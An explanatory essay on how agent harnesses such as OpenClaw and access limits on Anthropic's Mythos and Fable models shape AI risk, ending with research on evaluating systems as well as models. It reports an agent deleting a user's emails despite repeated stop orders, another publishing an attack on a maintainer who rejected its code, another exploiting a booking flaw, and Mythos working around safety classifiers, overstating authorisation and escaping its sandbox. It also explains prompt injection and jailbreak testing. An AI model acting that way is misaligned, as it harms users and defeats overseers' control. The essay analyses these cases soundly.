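Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 after building it over a weekend. He called it WhatsApp Relay, then Clawd, a pun on Claude that Anthropic's lawyers asked him to drop, then Moltbot, and from 30 January 2026 OpenClaw. The post announcing that name reported more than 100,000 stars on GitHub and two million visitors in one week. The newsletter article *Agents Unleashed* mentions a late-January post on the technology forum Hacker News that drew attention to the project. By early March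 it had 247,000 stars, according to the UNU Campus Computing Centre. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer or a rented server. It sends requests to a model the user chooses, such as Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or DeepSeek, and Steinberger did not train a model for it. The January release added support for two more Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash. Users message the assistant from an ordinary chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the assistant breaks a goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs and tries to get past obstacles.

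### How text becomes an action

OpenClaw is a harness whose core is a loop, described in its documentation. When a message arrives, the program sends the model a single block of text, much as Grok's software does, containing instructions, the conversation and descriptions of the available tools. The model then returns either a reply for the user or a structured request to run a tool, according to freeCodeCamp's guide to the program. If the model requests a tool, OpenClaw runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. By default, one run can last up to 48 hours.

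At each turn, the model takes in text and produces text, as it does in a chat window. The software around it converts some of that text into actions.

OpenClaw also keeps notes between conversations. A file on the user's computer stores long-term facts and preferences, according to GoDaddy, which hosts OpenClaw installations. A mistaken note can therefore affect work the user requests weeks later.

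The assistant also keeps the permissions it is given, so a user only has to connect an email account once. OpenClaw's security documentation from spring 2026 says that, by default, the program runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval. The sandbox, a sealed-off area where commands can do less damage, is off unless the user turns it on. The assistant can also schedule jobs that keep running after the conversation that created them ends.

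OpenClaw puts other people's words in the same block of text as the owner's instructions. By default, a stranger who messages the assistant gets a short code, and the program ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. But if the owner asks for a summary of the day's email, the model receives the text of every email, including any sentence a sender wrote to look like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenClaw labels outside text as untrusted, but the model may follow instructions in it anyway, and the documentation says the problem "is not solved".

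### From a bad sentence to a deleted file

Suppose someone asks an AI how to free up space on a laptop, and the model wrongly treats every photograph with "copy" in its name as a duplicate. In a chat window, the model recommends deleting them, but the owner remembers that the copies are the retouched wedding pictures and ignores the advice. In a harness with access to the folder, the same model makes the same mistake but issues a delete command, and the program runs it before the owner notices the error.

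Long jobs multiply the opportunities for such mistakes. If each step has a chance p of a harmful mistake, independent of the other steps, then over n steps:

chance of at least one harmful mistake = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a mistake at each step is 0.5% (an invented figure), the chance of at least one mistake in 40 steps is about 18%. If a person checks every step and catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 2%. But approval prompts add friction, and someone who has to click "yes" 40 times will probably stop reading them.

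Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of her email in much this way in February 2026. She had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. It began deleting emails anyway. In the screenshots Willison describes, she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it carried on, and she ran to the computer to stop it.

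Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary so that the text still fits the model's limit. The summary left out her instruction. She had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but said she did not know whether she had missed one. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails.

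The model may be partly at fault, since a better summary would have kept the instruction. But only that instruction in the conversation protected the inbox. If Yue's setup had required her approval in the software before any deletion, that safeguard would have remained in place even after the summary dropped the instruction. OpenClaw's documentation likewise describes instructions to the model as "soft guidance only" and leaves enforcement to approvals, sandboxing and limits on tools.

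### Exposed installations and hostile add-ons

Many of OpenClaw's reported security problems don't depend on which model it uses. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites reports of about 500,000 installations that anyone on the internet could reach. More than 30,000 of them had serious security risks, and over 15,000 (roughly 3%) had known flaws that would let an outsider run commands. A more careful model wouldn't protect against those flaws, because an attacker who can run commands directly doesn't need to persuade the model.

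The program's default settings, at least by spring 2026, accept connections only from the owner's computer. So people probably exposed many of the installations by changing a setting, perhaps to reach the assistant from elsewhere.

Add-ons are another weakness. OpenClaw's users can install plugins and "skills", packages that teach the assistant new tasks, and many come from strangers. In January 2026 Cisco's security researchers tested one skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. Plugins run inside the main program, so a malicious one has the same access as the program. ClawHub, the project's online store for skills, now screens uploads automatically, but it wrongly flags some of them. Of the more than 700 moderation cases the team closed in one month of spring 2026, about 460 were appeals over such errors.

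Counts of vulnerabilities vary widely. *ASTELD* reports more than 100 security advisories in public trackers within five months. OpenClaw counted 1,309 reports on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which it published 535 and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it closed 95. Steinberger complains that many of the reports described little more than the agent running commands, which is its purpose.

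He has a point, but the project also decides what counts as invalid. According to its documentation, it usually closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also breaks a permission check or the sandbox. If a hidden sentence in an email led an assistant to forward private files that it had permission to read and send, the owner would be harmed, but the project might not record a vulnerability.

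*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, prompted the same disagreement. In it, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they gave the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. Part of this objection is weak because, by the project's own account, an ordinary installation also has no sandbox and runs commands without asking. The administrator rights are a better objection, as is the fact that OpenClaw's designers intended each agent to serve one trusted person.

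*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that the severity of the risks depends on how people deploy the program: whether several people share it, whether outsiders can message it, whether it uses third-party skills and which accounts it can access.

### Faults that come from the model

Some incidents happened without a security flaw. In February 2026 an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw offered a small code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. A volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the request. Willison reports that the agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The harness let the agent publish the post, but the hostility came from the model, unless the account's owner had asked for it.

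*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) offers a way to separate faults in the harness from faults in the model. It ran OpenClaw through 205 test cases with GPT-5.4 mini and again with Kimi K2.5. With both models, the defences were weak when OpenClaw took in outside material and when it updated its stored state. Weak defences in planning and reasoning stood out only with Kimi. A weakness that remains when the model changes is probably in the harness, and one that disappears is probably in the model. This is only a rough guide, because the two models tested could share a weakness.

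### One model with two scores

Connecting a model to a laptop doesn't change its weights, but the combined system can delete files, which the model can't do alone. The claim that capability stays the same therefore applies only to the model.

Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro came from such a change of system. An even larger gap appeared on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the code and data. In late 2025 its developers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their standard harness, CORE-Agent. About a week later Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, showed them that the same model did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these figures:

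| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The developers later corrected errors in the grading, which raised the 78% score to 95%. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a cost of $87 for that run and $169 for the one that scored 42%. With CORE-Agent alone, Opus 4.5 would have looked worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1.

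The developers don't know why the gap was so large. The detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code. If so, part of the apparent harness effect comes from the models' training.

Gaps of this size are unusual. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 274 office and software tasks in seven harnesses, including OpenClaw. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored from 25.9 to 65.1 depending on the harness. In OpenClaw alone, the models scored from 58.3 to 73.1. *OfficePrism* (2026), another test of business tasks, found gaps of 3.5 to 15.4 points when the same model ran in five harnesses. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which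 combines many benchmarks, the choice of model affected scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of harness.

Even these gaps may be partly noise, because agents rarely do the same thing twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Among the exceptions, one harness did not continue answers that had hit a length limit, and it trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model. With Claude Opus 5.5, though, all three solved between 93% and 95% of the easier tasks.

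So among well-built harnesses, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. We can't learn much from this about the move from chat to action, because all these studies compare one harness with another, and a model with no harness can't complete a task that requires it to change a file. The scores also don't show how much risk a harness adds. Two harnesses could solve the same number of tasks even if only one of them requires approval before deleting anything.

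A system's capability is what a model can do with a particular set of tools and permissions. OpenClaw probably added little to what models could do at their best, since developers already had harnesses such as Claude Code. But for someone who had only used a chat app, it greatly increased what the system could do.

### Had the models become good enough?

OpenClaw and other agents may have spread mainly because models had finally become capable enough to run them. In 2023, AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a similar loop and attracted enormous attention, but it often got stuck on real work. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, the same month as OpenClaw, and gained far more from Claude Code than the older models did. OpenClaw's documentation also recommends using the strongest recent model for any agent with tools, because weaker ones misuse tools and follow hidden instructions more often.

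The UNU Campus Computing Centre takes the opposite view, that AI acting on users' behalf, rather than smarter models, defines the current wave. This understates the importance of capability, since few people would hand over their inbox to an assistant that failed at most tasks. But capability doesn't explain the timing well. OpenClaw had been available for about two months before it took off in late January, and publicity explains its sudden growth better than any change in the models.

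Better models probably made such an agent worth running, while OpenClaw made it usable for people who would never have written their own loop on the API. Running a 2023 model in the 2026 version of OpenClaw would test this directly, but Yao and colleagues tested only recent models, all of which did reasonably well in OpenClaw.

Capability also affects what goes wrong. A stronger model is less likely to obey instructions hidden in an email, but it may find ways to reach its goal that its owner never intended. ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026) summarises a case from the security magazine CSO in which an OpenClaw agent, asked to make a gym booking, used a flaw in the booking system to manipulate the appointment queue. A model that could only chat might have noticed the flaw but could not have used it.

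### What developers and companies changed

OpenClaw's developers tightened the rules on who can give an agent orders, even where ordinary users lost some features as a result. They moved functions out of the core program into plugins, so that a fault in one outside component has fewer ways to reach users, and stored passwords separately to keep them out of the text the model receives. Users can also run GPT models through Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, which can check each action before it happens.

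Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a foundation took over the project. OpenAI later paired the project with the security company Trail of Bits, whose audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The developers fixed all that needed action. Some of the flaws were specific to software that acts over many steps. For example, permissions did not always carry over correctly from one step to the next, and an agent in the middle of a long job could keep access that its owner had withdrawn.

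In March 2026 the Chinese authorities told state agencies and banks not to use OpenClaw on office computers, while Tencent, a Chinese technology company, offered services based on it. By May Microsoft was testing its own version.

The effect on harm is unknown because nobody has published a rate of lost files or unwanted messages per user from before and after the changes. Steinberger says security reports fell significantly as the software improved, but the project had also published clearer rules on which reports it would reject, which may have discouraged people from sending them.

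Meanwhile, the program has become easier to use and share. The earlier security documentation assumed a single user, but a later version of OpenClaw also supports teams whose members trust each other. Administrators can give team members different roles, but the project warns that these are "collaboration guardrails" and do not isolate users. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation faster and simpler, but users still had to turn on the sandbox themselves.

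## Claude Mythos and limits on who may use a model

In the same months that OpenClaw put existing models within reach of more people, Anthropic limited its newest model to selected organisations. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. It considered the model too good at attacking software to sell openly, so it offered access only through a programme called Project Glasswing.

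### The limits of April 2026

Anthropic describes the first recipients as "cyber defenders and critical software infrastructure providers". They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeed. Their job was to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million for groups that secure open-source software. About 50 organisations had access by mid-May, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), and Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more.

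Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Defenders can't patch flaws they don't know about, so it matters a great deal whether they or attackers get such a model first. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into almost all the world's software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, also supported the limits, though he expected such abilities to spread soon.

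Anthropic made this decision because of the model's capability. It had released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public two months earlier and could have sold Mythos Preview through the same apps and API. Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and it was far better at breaking into computer systems. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a system card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, without putting the model on sale.

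Some people suspected that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview as marketing. InfoQ (2026) mentions a Reddit thread in which commenters recalled GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI announced but held back over safety concerns, and that turned out to be harmless. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as its successor, and Anthropic later rationed even the successor on its subscription plans because of limited capacity. The danger could be real under either motive, and the maintainers of OpenBSD could check for themselves whether the flaw was real.

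### Nine weeks later

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic told its partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, but the software around the model now screened requests about hacking, biology and chemistry before the model could answer them. Anthropic's explanation for the public release mentions only these filters, but the partners had also had nine weeks to patch software, which may have helped make the release seem acceptable.

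Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days into the public release, after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned in July, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations once the government approved it.

### One model under two access regimes

The same arrangement applies to the current versions, which Anthropic announced together on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is more exact, describing the weights as identical. The table draws on Anthropic's product pages *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

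| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Subscribers to paid plans, and developers through the API | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted |
| Hacking and biology requests | Weaker models answer many of them | Looser safeguards |
| How long Anthropic keeps the data | 30 days by default | 30 days by default |
| Price | $8 for each million units of text sent to the model, $40 for each million it writes | The same |

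Anthropic describes nearly the same danger for both products. It warns that people could misuse Fable 5.2 for "wide-reaching cyberattacks" or to build biological weapons, and that Mythos 5.2 could do both good and harm. It considers Fable 5.2 acceptable for general use because of the filters, and Mythos 5.2 acceptable without all of them because it vets the users. The company therefore judges the risk of misuse for the whole product, including who can buy it.

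Anthropic takes a different approach to the risk that the model itself will misbehave. When it released Fable 5, it tested Mythos 5 for deception and similar faults and reasoned that Fable's results would be much the same because its weights were too. It rated this risk as low for version 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The two versions differ little on benchmarks of ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. For hacking, the company lists only Mythos 5.2's scores, so we can't tell how much ability the filters remove from Fable 5.2. In June, it did publish a test of the filters on Fable 5. With the filters set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on tasks at which Mythos 5 was,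 according to Anthropic, the strongest model in the world. This is the largest effect of an interface on a fixed model among the cases so far, but the test didn't include attempts to get around the filters, which a real attacker would certainly make.

### Vetting, monitoring and filters

Users are vetted before they can send a request. Security teams and life scientists apply to separate verification programmes, and approval in one field does not necessarily give access in the other. Under the biology programme that Anthropic planned in June, for example, researchers would get a model without the biology filters but with the hacking filters still on. An account check then has to tie each request to an approved user. Limiting Fable to paying customers also helps slightly with this, as X's similar limit did for Grok's image requests.

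Monitoring can catch misuse that vetting users before giving them access can't. In April, automated classifiers monitored the partners' use of Mythos Preview for misuse but did not block anything, according to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the system card. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Fable's filters are also classifiers, but they can stop the main model from answering. In most of Anthropic's apps, flagged questions about hacking then go to Opus 4.8, and flagged questions about biology go to Opus 5. So the name Fable covers several models. An attacker caught by the filter still gets an answer, but only from a weaker model that was already public. If the filter worked perfectly, Fable would add nothing to what that person could already do.

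The safeguards don't work perfectly. In June, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests, and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can catch them in time. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in the company's tests of version 5.1 ran on the older fallback model, which limits the damage to what that model can do.

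Vetting reduces expected harm by limiting how many people can use a model, while a filter reduces the chance that a risky use succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable has 10 million users and one in 100,000 wants to carry out a serious attack. That makes 100 attackers, and a filter that stops 99% of them leaves one. If Mythos has 10,000 users and the same share of attackers, the expected number of attackers is 0.1 even with no filter. A small group with full access can therefore be safer than a large group with a good filter, if the group stays small and nobody else gets in.

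### What the restrictions cost

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to be too strict, and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affected some users much more than others. At launch they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist paying for Fable would have been affected more than a novelist, who might never notice the filters.

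If attackers are rare, nearly all the people a filter stops will be innocent. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the filter stops 4% of sessions. It then stops 400 of every 10,000 sessions, and at least 399 of those are harmless.

Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filters. It reported that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5 did at launch, though its filters were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5. Paddo reports that the hacking filters lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by about 5.1 points because they mistakenly intervened on tasks with no security content.

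A filter can also damage trust in the product. After Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent. Paddo says an outside benchmarking firm found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had earlier planned an even less detectable safeguard. For some requests about developing advanced AI, it would have altered the prompt or adjusted the model's internal workings to make the answers less useful. Users would not have been told, so they might have acted on a weakened answer without knowing to look elsewhere. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company dropped the plan within 48 hours after an outcry.

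### How long the limits can last

A thief with an approved user's login would get the model without Fable's filters, and the risk of such a theft grows with the number of partners. If each organisation had a 1% chance of having an account stolen in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Monitoring might still catch the thief. A leak of the weights would be much worse, because Anthropic could not control a copy on someone else's machine. Information about Mythos Preview leaked by accident on 26 March, 12 days before the announcement, but the model itself did not leak.

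Other models also catch up. By November, Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, which it recommends for everyday work, had overtaken the restricted model of two months earlier on two hacking tests and one of protein design:

| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (hacking) | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known flaws) | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Protein design | 79.1% | 82.6% |

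Anthropic can put filters on Opus 5.5 too, but it can't control what its rivals release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on OpenAI's own version of CyScenarioBench, which used different tasks, so the two companies' scores don't show which is ahead. If a developer publishes the weights of a similarly able model, anyone can remove its safeguards. Restricting access may delay such a release somewhat, because competitors have to query a model to distil it, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic says competitors have tried to do this with Claude on a large scale.

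Anthropic has relaxed part of the original limit. Since version 5.1 in September, Fable has let everyone search source code for flaws, using a model at least as good at security work as the one Anthropic withheld in April. It still blocks help with exploiting those flaws. Defenders had less than five months' head start in finding flaws with such a model, which helps if they used the time to patch. Enterprise customers can also use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches for a person to review. They don't need the approval required for direct access, because the product restricts what the model will do for them.

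### Keeping a model inside the company

Some risks arise even when nobody outside the company uses the model. During internal use at Anthropic, monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish its task rather than pursue a goal of its own. An outside testing partner also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic rated that incident as minor, but in the same system card it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking tests.

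By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further than vetting. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debate inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees think future models should stay inside the companies, perhaps with outsiders using them only through products for particular fields, much as Claude Security works now. Others think the companies should stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of the staff.

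Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A company that sells access to models has an interest in rejecting an internal-only rule, but the evidence supports Anthropic on this point. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

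An internal model can also help build its successor. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He disputes the company's decision that version 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this risk. When a company keeps a powerful model to itself, others also have to trust the company not to misuse it. Mowshowitz pointed out in April that Anthropic could have used the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

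Growing capability started the argument, as it had in April, rather than a new product or a wider audience. Restricting access gave defenders time in the spring because the main danger was misuse by outsiders. It offers much less protection against a model that escapes its sandbox while the company is testing it.

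## Whether evaluations should test interfaces as well as models

Anthropic sells the same model as both Fable and Mythos, but only one of them is available to any paying customer. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both, so it couldn't explain this difference in access. Researchers have disagreed since early 2024 about how much such a test can establish.

### Is safety a property of the model?

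In March 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI safety is not a model property* on their site, now called AI as Normal Technology. It is mainly about misuse, and its argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model usually doesn't know what that will be, and a person with bad intentions can keep the information from it.
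3. A model can therefore prevent misuse only by refusing everything that might serve a bad purpose, which also blocks the harmless uses.
4. So defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as millions of honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To be sure that a model wrote no phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work regardless of who wrote the message.

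The essay makes the same point about propaganda. It cites research in which true but misleading social media content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did. A model that refused to write anything false could still accurately summarise a real news story, and a propagandist could then add misleading context.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also listed sexual images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed. Grok had the same problem with the photographs on X. A developer can still make a model refuse all nudes, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is often worthwhile, because it is a smaller loss than a model refusing to write emails.

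Cullen's (2024) published reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. A law teacher who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology wrote that people can also misuse aircraft and medicines, yet regulators still check that both are safe in ordinary use.

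A model is most likely to lack context when it receives a single request from a stranger. Wybitul (2025) notes that the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked and why, and proposes verifying users to supply the missing context. Anthropic's vetting for Mythos does roughly this. An agent that writes a phishing email, builds the fake web page and sends the link also sees far more of the plan than a chatbot asked only for the email, although a careful criminal could divide the work between several accounts. The lack of context therefore depends partly on the interface, and the operator can reduce it.

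The argument is weaker for abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. Software defenders have good uses for a model that can break into most computer systems, but hardly anyone would want the whole public to have access to it. Someone has to test the model to discover that it has this ability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they want red teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful results from a system) to give early warning of new abilities.

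Released weights cause a different problem for the claim that defences belong outside the model. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) sort the ways to restrict a model into three layers: its training data, its weights and internal workings, and the system around it. Someone who downloads the weights can discard the third layer. Email scanners would still catch some phishing, because they belong to the recipient's email service. Other harms have no such checkpoint between the model and the victim, so protection has to be in the model itself or depend on how hard the rest of the crime is.

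Narayanan and Kapoor thought that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but two years later Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws. Their argument is convincing for misuse that looks like ordinary work, but Cullen's reply is more convincing for rare and dangerous abilities.

### The same questions in an app and through the API

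Most researchers test models through the API because software can send thousands of questions that way. If the interface affects a model's risk, the results may not hold for the app the public uses.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered identical questions through the API and through the chatbot interface. The researchers asked every question five times, in a fresh chat with memory turned off. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between the API scores of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. On one test of common-sense reading, the gap was 19 points.

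The API and the apps also ranked the seven systems differently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They disagreed most where scores were close together, which is where people rely most on rankings. Giving the API publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts hardly changed the gap in accuracy.

Companies don't confirm that an app and the matching API service run the same weights, so some of the gap between their results may come from the model. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to the interface, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether an API score applies to the app.

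We can't correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount, because its direction varies. In Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API. It also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, through the API as in the app. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app did worse. An API test would therefore have overstated the risk of GPT-4o in the app and understated that of GPT-5. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, but the two human graders and the AI grader all produced the same overall pattern.

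The same app can give different safety advice depending on whether the user types or speaks. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of four chatbots a message from a distressed person who had been hurt in a fight, 30 times in each format. When the message was typed into the app, all four advised medical care every time. When it was spoken, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times. Spoken replies were mostly much shorter, which explains some of the drop, but GPT's were about as long as its typed ones. Through the API, all four always advised care, but none ever asked whether the person was safe. Several of the API versions were different models, so the comparison between speech and typing is more reliable, though the study tested only one scenario.

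Benchmark scores can also miss differences between interfaces. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that apps and APIs often relied on different sources even when they gave the same answer. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models filled in personality questionnaires and came across as less hostile through the API.

### The Oxford argument and its test

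Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give a general reason for such results. The Oxford team writes the behaviour of a product as

B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour, M the model's weights, S the software around it (including its system prompt, memory, tools and screen) and C the context, meaning who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision.

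Suppose two hospitals use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other has software that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. Any test of the model alone gives the same result for both hospitals, so nobody could use it to tell which has the safer product.

The logic is sound, but it proves only that a model test can't settle the question. M could still predict B well enough for most purposes if changes in S and C hardly affected B. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts and refusals, the choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. Only measurement can show how far a model test falls short, and the shortfall will differ from one kind of behaviour to another.

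The team had two outside coders examine 16 benchmarks to find out what existing tests measure. The coders scored each from 0 to 2 on eight features of real use, such as whether the benchmark tests how the model handles unclear requests or how well it remembers what a user said earlier. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores before discussing the rest.

None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by including its assumptions, uncertainty or sources. Only one even partly covered whether users can steer how the model works. Even WildBench, which draws its tasks from more than a million conversations with real users, got a zero on six of the eight features because it grades a single reply to each task.

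The coding was strict. One coder gave the HELM benchmark partial credit for its measures of explanation, but the final score was zero because those measures serve researchers rather than users. The eight features come from research on how people work with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that specialists in another field would have chosen others. But the finding about checking is hard to dismiss as an artefact of these choices, because a benchmark could avoid a zero by scoring in some way the help users get with checking.

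The team then tested three models with four system prompts. One was plain, one told the model to clarify the request first, one to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one to help the user verify the answer. Each model received 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, which made 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out important details. Two coders who didn't know which prompt the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for help with checking the answer. The table gives the average scores for the 12 incomplete questions.

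| | Plain prompt | Prompt to help users verify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The same few lines of instruction raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions but didn't change GPT-4o's average. Llama did best with the plain prompt, but its decline could be chance because there were so few transcripts. The models also came from different generations, and GPT-4o was almost two years old. No users took part, so we don't know whether anyone would have followed the suggestions for checking.

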